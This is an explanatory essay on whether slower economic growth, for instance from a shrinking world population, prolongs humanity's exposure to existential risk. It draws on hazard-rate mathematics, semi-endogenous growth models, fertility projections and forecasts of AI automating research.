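# Slower economic growth and prolonged exposure to existential risk

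## What does prolonged exposure to existential risk mean?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some other loss just as complete and permanent. Prolonged exposure to it means more years spent in conditions where such a disaster could happen. Getting through a dangerous period quickly is safer if each extra year adds risk, as each extra minute does for a driver under a crumbling cliff. Going slowly is safer if speed itself adds risk, as it does for a driver on ice. Much of the disagreement about economic growth and human survival is about which of these situations humanity is in.

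The question matters in practice because progress can slow, and falling birth rates are one possible cause. Kuruc argues in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024) that a smaller population makes its discoveries later. Whether a later discovery makes survival less likely depends on what the discovery is and on the risks people face while they wait for it.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), an early paper on the concept, warned that accelerating technology might be bringing humankind to "a critical phase in its career". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) formally models how the pace of technology affects existential risk. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so a war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not count.

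### Adding up the hazard

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X. The probability of survival, S, follows from it:

S = e^(−X)

where e is the constant 2.718. The exponential comes in because survival means getting through one year after another. A hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 99.9% chance of getting through the first year, 99.9% of 99.9% for the first two, and so on. Over 100 years X comes to 0.1, which makes S about 90.5% and the chance of catastrophe about 9.5%. Over 1,000 years X comes to 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. A thousand years at a tenth of a percent might seem to add up to certainty, but humanity can die out only once, and the later years count only in histories where it got through the earlier ones. Over 10,000 years, roughly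 the age of farming, the chance of survival drops to about 1 in 22,000.

A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if X, the total hazard over all time, is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t^κ, where t is time, X is finite only when κ is greater than 1. A hazard that falls in simple inverse proportion to time therefore falls slightly too slowly.

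Four invented paths, each starting from 0.1% a year, make the difference visible.

| How the hazard changes | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t (half as high after 100 years, a tenth after 900) | 93% | 79% | 40% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t² (a quarter as high after 100 years, a hundredth after 900) | 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
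| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

On the second path, the danger recedes in every generation, yet a catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only dangers that people create, so surviving "forever" in their sense means lasting until a natural disaster ends civilization. This standard is useful because it separates paths on which the danger is temporary (often called a "time of perils") from paths on which it never really passes. Still, one could reasonably find "forever" a strange standard and think a 40% chance of lasting a million years is not a bad prospect.

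### State risk and transition risk

Whether slower progress raises X depends on where the hazard comes from. Bostrom distinguished two sources in the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

State risk comes from technologies that already exist, and it accumulates with each year spent at that level of technology. Governments could launch nuclear weapons in any year, for example, so living with nuclear arsenals for twenty years means about twice the exposure of living with them for ten. Natural dangers work the same way. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is a year longer.

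Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from developing new technologies and accumulates with each advance. An example is an untested invention that might destroy everything when someone first switches it on. If it works, that danger is over. Waiting ten years to switch it on does not, by itself, change the chance that it goes wrong. In their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) mention work at a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

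A single technology can pose both a transition risk and a state risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a transition risk that was over within seconds. The nuclear arsenals that followed pose a state risk that continues today.

A transition can also be a way out of a dangerous state. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligent AI to bypass surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease has a small risk of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. The operation carries a much larger risk over a few hours, but if it succeeds, it removes most of the daily risk. Bostrom uses the comparison for the narrower question of what would be best for people already alive, but the same tradeoff applies to existential risk. Deciding whether to postpone a transition requires weighing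 the risk of the transition against the risk of waiting.

According to the EA Forum entry, transition risk is larger than state risk because human-made risks make up far more of the total than natural ones, and human-made risks tend to be transition risks while natural risks tend to be state risks. That inference seems hasty, because some human-made risks are state risks. Nuclear arsenals persist from year to year, and so would a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. Bostrom's 2014 judgement, as reported in *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, was more specific. He thought the state risks of waiting in a world before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. This claim is about only one technology, and a reader who doubts it will see the risks of waiting quite differently.

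### Stagnation and deceleration

"Slower progress" can also mean either stagnation, in which technology stops advancing, or deceleration, in which it passes through the same levels more slowly.

Suppose a dangerous level of technology lasts a century, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and better defences then bring the hazard close to zero. The century adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, X. If growth is half as fast, this period lasts two centuries and adds 0.2, so the chance of surviving it falls from about 90% to 82%. Under stagnation, the better defences never arrive, so X grows without limit and the probability of survival is zero.

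If the only danger is one future invention with a 5% chance of ending the world on its first day, slower growth delays that day but doesn't change the 5% chance. Stagnation before that day removes the danger entirely. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, complete stagnation is likewise the safest path if the whole hazard comes from developing new technology, but it makes catastrophe inevitable if the hazard comes from the level of technology already reached.

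Halting research would presumably remove some of the hazard and leave the rest. If the hazard were 1% a century, and four fifths of it came from things that already exist, ending all research would cut it to 0.8% a century and keep it there permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, complain that a growing literature weighs growth against survival while assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. That assumption is hard to defend when nuclear weapons already exist.

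Freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe only if the freeze never ends. A ten-year pause at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds 0.01 to X, which multiplies the probability of survival by about 0.99. The pause could offset that loss by making some coming invention a little safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revised paper, goes too far when it argues from the guarantee of catastrophe under a freeze and treats any pause as nothing but added exposure.

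### How large is the hazard?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also adopt the 0.1% a year used in these examples as their figure for the present day. They take it from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, which built 0.1% a year into the discount rate to allow for the possibility that future generations would not exist. Many people have since cited the number, but it is a convenient assumption rather than a measurement.

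The evidence is better for natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), whose result Trammell and Aschenbrenner report, put the natural extinction rate below one in 870,000 a year. They relied on the long record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species typically last. Long survival is evidence of a low hazard. At one in 870,000 a year, a lineage has about a one-in-ten chance of lasting two million years, which is roughly the age of the human genus. At ten times that hazard, the chance is about one in ten billion. Evidence from other species helps answer the objection that the human record alone is bound to look reassuring, since no species is around to record its own extinction. People can observe other species that died out as well as those that survived.

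Human-made dangers have no comparable record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner date the possibility of nuclear war between superpowers from 1949, 77 years ago. A world with a hazard of 0.1% a year has about a 93% chance of surviving that long, and a world with a hazard of 1% a year still has about a 46% chance. Our survival so far is therefore only weak evidence for the lower hazard over the higher one, and estimates have to rely on judgement.

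The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Ord also gave a personal estimate for each danger, the largest being one in ten for AI. He meant the numbers only to indicate the right order of magnitude.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gathered estimates from specialists in the various dangers and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the specialists put it at 6%. The estimate for extinction from natural causes was 0.004%, well below the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had derived from the historical record.

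These numbers cover different periods. Converting each into the constant yearly hazard that would produce it puts them on one scale.

| Estimate | As stated | Equivalent hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, natural causes | 0.004% by 2100 | 0.00005% |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, natural causes | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 0.00012% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 1% by 2100 | 0.013% |
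| Specialists, all causes | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% a year | 0.1% |
| Ord, all causes | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 0.18% |

Every estimate of the risk from all causes is at least a hundred times the upper limit for natural risk. If these estimates are even roughly right, humans create almost all of the hazard. The estimates otherwise differ widely. Ord's is about fourteen times that of the superforecasters. Over 1,000 years at a constant hazard, the superforecasters' rate gives a 12% chance of catastrophe, and Ord's gives 84%.

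Some of this gap comes from different definitions. The tournament figures are for extinction, while Ord also counts disasters that leave survivors with no prospect of recovery. In *Extinction risks and resilience*, Johannes Kattan (2022) finds very limited consensus on what existential risk means or how likely it is, and proposes treating extinction separately from other existential risks. Kattan also concludes that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction. If so, nuclear war, the standard example of a state risk, may contribute less to X than its prominence suggests, unless X also includes permanent collapse.

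The rest of the gap between superforecasters and specialists is harder to explain. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve soon, and it is unclear how much of that skill carries over to an event decades away that has never happened. Specialists know the subject better, but people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Neither group's forecasts of extinction by 2100 can be scored until that year.

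Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call the probabilities of the various AI scenarios highly uncertain. Bostrom (2026) treats the risk from AI as a parameter and calculates the best launch date for a range of values. It is probably best to treat any of these figures the same way, as an input to vary, and to check the conclusion at both ends of the range. Estimates will also change, sometimes because the hazard itself has changed and sometimes because of new evidence about it, and these reasons are easy to confuse. Emissions cuts, for example, made the danger from climate change smaller than it would have been, while new evidence on how strongly the climate responds to emissions suggested that part of the danger had never been as large as people feared.

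A single probability for the century also does not show whether the risk is spread evenly over the years or concentrated in a few inventions, or what happens to it after 2100. The constant rates in the table are therefore only a convenience. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. The EA Forum entry treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk, and such a risk need not grow just because the century's developments take longer.

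## Would a shrinking population slow growth?

The world's population is still growing, but women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990 and barely enough to replace their own generation. One person in four lives in a country whose population has already peaked. The UN's latest revision, *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the chance that the world's population will peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In its central projection, as summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the population reaches 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100.

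The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much sooner. Their August 2026 paper, *Terra Incognita*, puts the peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (2026) reports, in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, that they expect a peak of 9 billion and estimate fertility in 2026 at about 2.2 births per woman or lower. That is roughly the replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before. Replacement is about 2.1 where few people die young, and slightly higher for the world as a whole. Their estimate of current fertility differs from the UN's by only about 0.1 births per woman, so most of the gap between the peak dates probably comes from different assumptions about later decades. They find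 fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any of them.

The population would shrink slowly at first, because the large generations born earlier would still be alive. After that, the speed of the decline would depend on fertility. If women have 1.5 children on average, when 2.1 are needed to replace the population, each generation is about 70% as large as the last. With thirty years between generations, the population then falls by about 1.1% a year. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, projected such scenarios country by country. If the whole world settles after 2100 at 1.2 births per woman, the recent rate in East Asia, fewer than a billion people are left by 2340, and that number halves in the following forty years. At 1.4 births per woman, the population falls to a billion in 2370.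 If fertility stays below replacement permanently, only about 26 billion more people will ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

### Would the decline stop by itself?

People often assume that a shrinking population would slow growth. Geruso and Spears (2026) argue in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that persistent low fertility is the more likely future. They point out that fertility wouldn't have to keep falling for the population to shrink. At any steady rate below two children per two adults, "the slide down would continue indefinitely".

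The evidence depends on the difference between two ways of counting births. The usual rate covers a single year, and it can dip and recover simply because women have their children later. The cohort rate counts how many children women born around the same time have over their lives. Wherever cohort rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. More women have no children, and those who become mothers have fewer. Policies that encourage births can raise the yearly rate considerably without much changing the number of children women eventually have.

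One objection is that evolution could reverse the decline. Families that want many children may pass on that preference until their descendants make up most of the population. The usual example is Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has had more than seven births per woman in recent decades. But Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that inheritance does not guarantee a recovery. Enough children would have to keep their parents' habits, and the large families would have to stay large. A group that averages four children per woman today could average fewer than two a century from now.

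This case is strong for the next few decades but weaker for the next few centuries. Countries have had low fertility for only a short time compared with the length of these projections, and nobody knows how a society would react to a century of population decline. Spears and colleagues present their scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. In these scenarios, the population settles at about 8 billion if fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion if the return starts in 2175.

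### From people to ideas

A smaller population would not obviously be poorer, because each person would have more land and, for a while, more machines. The machines are a weak reason for optimism because they wear out. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) notes that capital per person keeps rising only if the population shrinks faster than capital depreciates. Shrinking populations fall by perhaps 1% a year, while capital depreciates by 3% to 5% or more.

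A shrinking population could slow growth by producing fewer new ideas. In 1990, the economist Paul Romer based a theory of growth on the fact that everyone can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can rotate their crops, for example, while a tractor can plough only one field at a time. If the population, its tractors and its fields all double, output doubles even without new ideas. If the larger population also discovers more ideas, output more than doubles and income per person rises.

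Finding new ideas also takes people. In models like Romer's, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, so a constant population produces constant growth forever. Charles Jones argued in 1995 that this did not fit the evidence, because the number of researchers had multiplied without growth speeding up. The natural explanation is that each further advance takes more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this pattern, finding for example that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

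In the notation that Kuruc uses, the relationship is

Ȧ/A = θN·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is its increase per year, so the left side is technology's growth rate. N is the population. θ combines the share of people who do research with how productive they are. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones sets β at about 3, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each time the level of technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research.

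With β at 3, technology can grow by 1% a year only if research effort grows by 3% a year. If the population grows by 1% a year and a fixed share of people work in research, lasting growth is a third of a percent a year. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because people inside it produce the ideas, but lasting growth requires a growing research effort.

Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time gives the solution:

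A(t) = (βθ × person-years lived since the start + A₀^β)^(1/β)

A₀ is the starting level of technology, and a person-year is one year lived by one person. Technology depends only on the number of person-years lived so far, not on the date, which is why Kuruc argues that a smaller population delays discoveries without making the average life poorer.

### The ceiling

A population of 10 billion that shrinks by 1% a year lives 10 billion person-years in the first year, 9.9 billion in the second, and so on. The total over all future time is 10 billion divided by 0.01, or one trillion, which a steady population of 10 billion would live in a century. However long the decline lasts, humanity can do only as much more research as it would in a hundred years at its peak size, so technology approaches a ceiling.

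Continuing population decline puts a ceiling on technology. A population that holds steady, even at a small size, keeps adding person-years, so its technology keeps advancing, though ever more slowly.

The ceiling is (1 + βg/η)^(1/β) times the level of technology when the decline begins, where g is the growth rate of technology at that moment and η (eta) is the yearly rate of population decline. If g and η are both 1% and β is 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times the starting level. Jones gives a range of 60% to 90% above the starting level. The 90% figure uses a β of 2 and assumes that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number in a given year yields only about 68% more ideas. The table applies the same formulas to other rates of decline, again starting from 1% growth.

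| Population decline per year | Births per woman, roughly | Ceiling if β = 3 | Ceiling if β = 2, with duplication | Ceiling if ideas get no harder (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.15 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 1.55 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 7.4 times |
| None | 2.1 | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If the population declines by 1% a year, technology gets halfway to its ceiling in about 50 to 75 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years alongside this example, but those figures fit a decline of 0.5% a year.) A more realistic population path makes the ceiling somewhat higher. Spears and colleagues project 26 billion future births. At up to 100 years each, those lives and the remaining years of everyone alive today add up to roughly 3 trillion person-years. With β at 3 and growth of 1% today, technology could then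 reach about 2.3 times its present level.

Such a ceiling matters most for survival if it lies below the level of technology at which the dangerous period ends. In that case, population decline leads to stagnation in the sense used earlier, and the remaining hazard never goes away.

### Empty Planet or Expanding Cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. In the alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, both population and income grow without limit. Which one occurs depends on fertility, which families choose in the fuller version of the model. Parents weigh the time children take against what they could earn in that time. They ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than a planner acting for the whole family line would choose.

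Jones shows that a society with a shrinking population can wait too long to adopt the planner's policy. As the population falls and knowledge grows, each additional researcher adds less relative to what people already know. Eventually the ideas an extra child would bring no longer justify a growing population, and even the planner's best path leads to the Empty Planet. In Jones's main example, this happens when technological growth has slowed to 0.1% a year.

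Starting from 1% growth, with the population falling by half a percent a year, the model reaches the point of no return after around two centuries. The result also depends on people's preferences. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster as people get richer than Jones assumes in the main example, the Expanding Cosmos disappears, and the planner ends up on the Empty Planet no matter when the policy starts. Jones calls the paper an exploration of a neglected possibility, not a forecast.

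The model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) seems more hopeful, because productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research is productive enough. But this doesn't imply continued growth, since output would also outpace population if it fell by 0.5% a year while population fell by 1%.

The effect of low fertility may be hard to notice over a few decades. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, accounts for slower technological progress, pensions, public debt, investment and pressure on natural resources, and finds a small negative effect that appears only after a long adjustment. Returning to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades, presumably because children consume for many years before they work. This is compatible with Jones's result, because a ceiling that takes centuries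 to reach makes little difference in the first fifty years.

### More researchers from fewer people

Research effort in the equation depends on the share of people who do research, which can rise, as well as on the size of the population. If β is 3, that share must have risen (or researchers must have become more productive) for growth to stay near 1% while the population grew by about 1% a year. If the share jumped tenfold just as the population began to fall by 1% a year, the ceiling on technology would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 times the starting level. The ceiling would only about double because ideas get harder to find so quickly.

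A shrinking population would also be older. At a long-run fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman, Spears and colleagues project about 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. Fewer than two in five people would then be of working age. During the transition to that age structure, the research workforce would shrink faster than the population unless careers became much longer.

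Many people who could do good research never get the chance, especially in poorer countries. Because ideas spread across borders, Jones counts the population of all the countries that create ideas, and that number can grow even while the world's population falls. If better schools and new laboratories quadrupled the number of researchers, and that number then fell by 1% a year, it would stay above its starting level for nearly 140 years. This could matter a great deal if the dangerous period is short. But this gain can happen only once, and fertility is now also falling in the countries with most of the unused talent.

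Better education for each child is a less promising substitute for population growth. Jones points out that it could work indefinitely only if a fixed period of schooling, say sixteen years, made each generation more capable than the last by a constant percentage. Every generation starts out knowing nothing, and Jones sees no evidence that the returns to schooling keep rising.

### AI as a researcher

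AI could remove the ceiling, because people can make more AI systems without having more children. It already does some research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In mathematics and programming, where computers can often check the answer, AI systems can solve some problems from start to finish.

How far AI can replace people depends on the work it hasn't automated. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of required tasks. Plenty of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another, so they call the scarce tasks "weak links". In their main setting, if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of US output, total output would rise by only about 18%.

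The same formula can be applied to research. Suppose AI did nine tenths of all research tasks infinitely well and left the rest to people. Research output would rise 2.7-fold, or about 27-fold if all the researchers AI freed moved to the remaining tenth. Even with the larger gain, technology would never exceed 4.3 times its level when the population began to decline, because research output would still shrink in proportion to the number of people doing the last tenth of the work.

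New ideas no longer depend on the number of people if the human share of the work keeps falling. On the same assumptions, research effort holds steady against a 1% yearly population decline if the share of tasks left to people falls by only about 0.7% a year, such as from 10% to 5% over a century. The ceiling disappears if that share keeps falling at this pace indefinitely, or if AI takes over every task, but it returns if automation stalls while some tasks still require people.

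Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of US private business, growth accelerates only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If progress across the whole economy comes to resemble progress in the computer industry, and every task is eventually automated, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. (The model no longer describes reality at that point, but the date shows roughly when growth would become extremely fast.) If people must always do some of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

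The simulations assume that the population grows by 1% a year, so they do not directly test the effect of a shrinking population. But in the version where some tasks always require humans, output eventually becomes proportional to the number of workers, and research receives a fixed share of output. A workforce that shrank forever would therefore lead back to the Empty Planet outcome.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are encouraging but rough. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no tasks had been automated after that year. The figure falls to 57% under less favourable assumptions about how well tasks substitute for one another. They used ChatGPT to measure how many tasks had been automated, a step they describe as "heroic". They also call the draft preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

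Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how quickly AI will speed up growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links, the tasks that limit output even when other tasks are done much faster. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks. In Jones's example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to predict modest effects in the medium term, even if AI continues to improve very quickly.

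Choosing a hypothesis may not remain a good example, since AI systems increasingly do this themselves. Physical experiments seem likely to remain an obstacle for longer, but they can slow research without making its pace depend on the number of people. A ten-year study of ageing takes ten years whether the world has 10 billion people or 1 billion. If robots can run the laboratory, a shrinking population no longer makes the study slower. AI could therefore end the dependence of new ideas on population size well before it produces the explosive growth that economists doubt.

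More automation may not always help. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) simulates researchers who combine existing ideas into new ones and use AI for part of the work. Once AI does more than about 80% of the tasks, the researchers begin to concentrate on combining ideas that are already close together, and beyond some point further automation slows the growth of knowledge. The simulation uses assumed functions, so it shows that this slowdown is possible but not that it is likely.

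### When the slowdown would arrive

A falling population would take decades to have much effect on technology. As a rough comparison, suppose the population falls by 1% a year from its early peak of 9 billion in 2056, which is probably faster than it would. There would then be nearly a fifth fewer person-years between now and 2100 than in the UN's projection. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1%, technology in 2100 would be only about 5% less advanced. The gap would widen in the following century, when the population would be much smaller than in the UN's projection.

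Even in the fast case of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only around 2060, at about the time of the earlier peak. If AI can do research without people by then, and governments do not deliberately hold it back, birth rates will have little influence on the pace of discovery. AI may also bring new dangers before it brings faster growth. Jones (2026) notes that weak links delay the benefits but may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. Falling birth rates would do little to prolong the dangers of the next few decades, but they could prolong any risk that remains after mid-century if research still depends on people.

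## Why would slower growth add to total risk?

Slower growth adds to state risk because people spend longer at each dangerous level of technology. The simplest version of this argument leaves out what governments might do about the danger and rests on the assumption that inventing things is not dangerous in itself.

### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the 1990s, he imagined life evolving on many worlds until some species discovers science and suddenly has the power to destroy itself. Some civilizations limit what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom.

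The philosopher Derek Parfit had already argued in 1984 that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because of all the future lives it would prevent. Ord took up both ideas in *The Precipice*, attributing the danger more to a lack of wisdom than to an excess of technology.

People who think existential risk is high today can expect a long future only if that risk is temporary, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. If the risk is 20% a century and never changes, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. At that rate, the chance of surviving a dangerous period is 64% if it lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about 1 in 70,000 if it lasts fifty.

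Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. Precautions make sense for the weekend, but over a year they would hardly help, and it would be better to enjoy whatever time is left. Thorstad uses the comparison to question how much it is worth spending to reduce existential risk, but it is also relevant to growth, because slower progress would lengthen the dangerous period.

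### Getting stuck

The philosopher William MacAskill worries in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that progress could stop at a bad moment. If people learned how to engineer deadly pathogens and technology then stalled before they learned how to stop them, the danger would last as long as the stall. MacAskill thinks a stall is likely because ideas are getting harder to find and the population will probably shrink. In the book's *End Notes*, he estimates that a given amount of research now produces about 1/500 as much progress as it did in 1800.

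He puts the chance that growth slows towards stagnation this century at 35%, making it the most likely of four scenarios. He gives 30% to faster growth, 25% to growth at about the present rate and 10% to a catastrophe that kills billions. He warns that these figures carry "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty".

A stall could end as soon as one country restarted progress. *My take on What We Owe the Future* (Lifland, 2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill explains why this might take a very long time. The world might come to share a single culture hostile to science, especially under a world government. A falling population would make it harder for an unusual society to restart progress alone, and repeated catastrophes could interrupt each attempt. He argues that even someone who gives a 90% chance to a stall of only a couple of centuries, and a 10% chance to one of ten thousand years,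 should expect it to last over a thousand years on average.

Using that average overstates the danger. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a stall of 1,180 years (the exact average) would carry a 69% chance of catastrophe. But with a 90% chance of a 200-year stall and a 10% chance of a 10,000-year one, the overall chance is only 26%. The rare, very long stalls account for most of the average length, but the chance of catastrophe during a stall can't exceed 100%, however long it lasts.

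MacAskill's own estimate of the hazard is also much lower than 0.1% a year. Excluding AI takeover, he puts the risk that civilization ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%. At those rates, the same mixture of short and long stalls carries a 1% to 8% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying by his 35% chance of stagnation gives a 0.4% to 3% risk of catastrophe from stagnation. The top of that range roughly equals his estimate for an AI takeover this century, so stagnation would still deserve attention, and more if technology stalled at a level more dangerous than today's.

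Lifland puts the chance of stagnation this century at 5%, a seventh of MacAskill's estimate, mainly because Lifland sees an 80% chance that AI transforms the economy by 2100. Five experienced forecasters, including Lifland, also arrived at 5% as a group, with individual estimates from 1% to 10%. Lifland thinks stagnation would last about 600 years on average, and expects some countries facing it to try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more talented researchers. Lifland concludes that MacAskill overrates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold, with most of the gap coming from their different estimates of how likely stagnation is.

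AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that Lifland's lower figure now looks more plausible. But Lifland disagrees about how likely a stall is and how long it would last. Both sides accept that a stall would extend the time of perils.

### Adding up risk by level of technology

MacAskill's concern is mainly with progress that nearly stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why progress that merely slows down can also add risk, a point that Bostrom and Ord had made informally. In their basic model, the hazard rate, δ (delta), depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology keeps advancing without limit, so it passes through each level exactly once. The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard added up over all future time:

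X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The next step is to add up the same risk over levels of technology instead of years. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, then a small advance, dA, takes a time of dA/Ȧ. Putting that in place of dt gives:

X = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Each level of technology therefore adds to total risk an amount equal to its hazard divided by the speed at which people pass through it. Similarly, the danger to the driver under the crumbling cliff on each metre of road is the rate of rockfall divided by the speed of the car.

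Halving the speed of growth at every level of technology doubles X, the cumulative risk. Because the probability of survival is e^(−X), doubling X squares that probability. If a dangerous stage of technology lasts 200 years with a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving it is 82%. At half speed the stage lasts 400 years, and the chance falls to 82% of 82%, or 67%.

| Speed of progress | Length of the dangerous stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
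|---|---|---|
| Double | 100 years | 10% |
| Normal | 200 years | 18% |
| 10% slower | 222 years | 20% |
| Half | 400 years | 33% |
| A quarter | 800 years | 55% |
| Stops partway | Forever | 100% |

A moderate slowdown would add a moderate amount of risk. MacAskill suggests in his notes that policies to promote growth can raise the level of technology but are very unlikely to change its growth rate forever. A temporary slowdown may likewise be more realistic than a permanent one. If technology grows by 1.5% a year for a century instead of 2%, and then returns to 2%, it ends up about 25 years behind. With a hazard of 0.1% a year throughout the delay, this adds 0.025 to X and multiplies the probability of survival by about 0.975.

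The risk a delay adds depends on the hazard at the level of development where it happens. A year of growth at half speed adds half a year's hazard at the current level, while the risk at later levels is postponed but unchanged. A slowdown therefore adds the most risk when the hazard is at its peak, and little if it comes before the dangerous period, however high the hazard later rises.

Faster growth can still look like a mistake to the people living through it. Suppose technology has to pass through three stages before the danger ends, with annual existential risks of 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.05%. Each stage takes 50 years at normal speed and 100 years at half speed.

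| Years from now | Chance of catastrophe so far, normal speed | Chance of catastrophe so far, half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 12% | 5% |
| 150 | 14% | 14% |
| 200 | 14% | 22% |
| 300 and later | 14% | 26% |

After a century, the slower world has been much safer, because it has only just reached the most dangerous stage. It loses this advantage over the next fifty years, and from then on its total risk remains higher than the faster world's. Within this model, someone who cared only about the next hundred years would be right to choose slower growth.

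Taken literally, the formula also implies that infinitely fast progress would be perfectly safe, because people would spend no time at any dangerous level. Few people would accept this, because a rush of new inventions could create dangers that the basic model leaves out.

### What if the danger never ends?

Faster growth improves the chance of surviving forever only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, and the rate affects only when it happens. The result also depends on all technologies speeding up or slowing down together, since a slowdown that mainly held back dangerous technologies could make people safer.

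Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that, in their basic model, faster progress either raises the chance of surviving forever or leaves it at zero. But if the date of a catastrophe matters, faster progress can still do harm by making the catastrophe happen sooner. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year today and more advanced technology would raise it to 0.1% permanently. Staying with today's technology gives humanity an expected 10,000 more years, while advancing cuts that to about 1,000.

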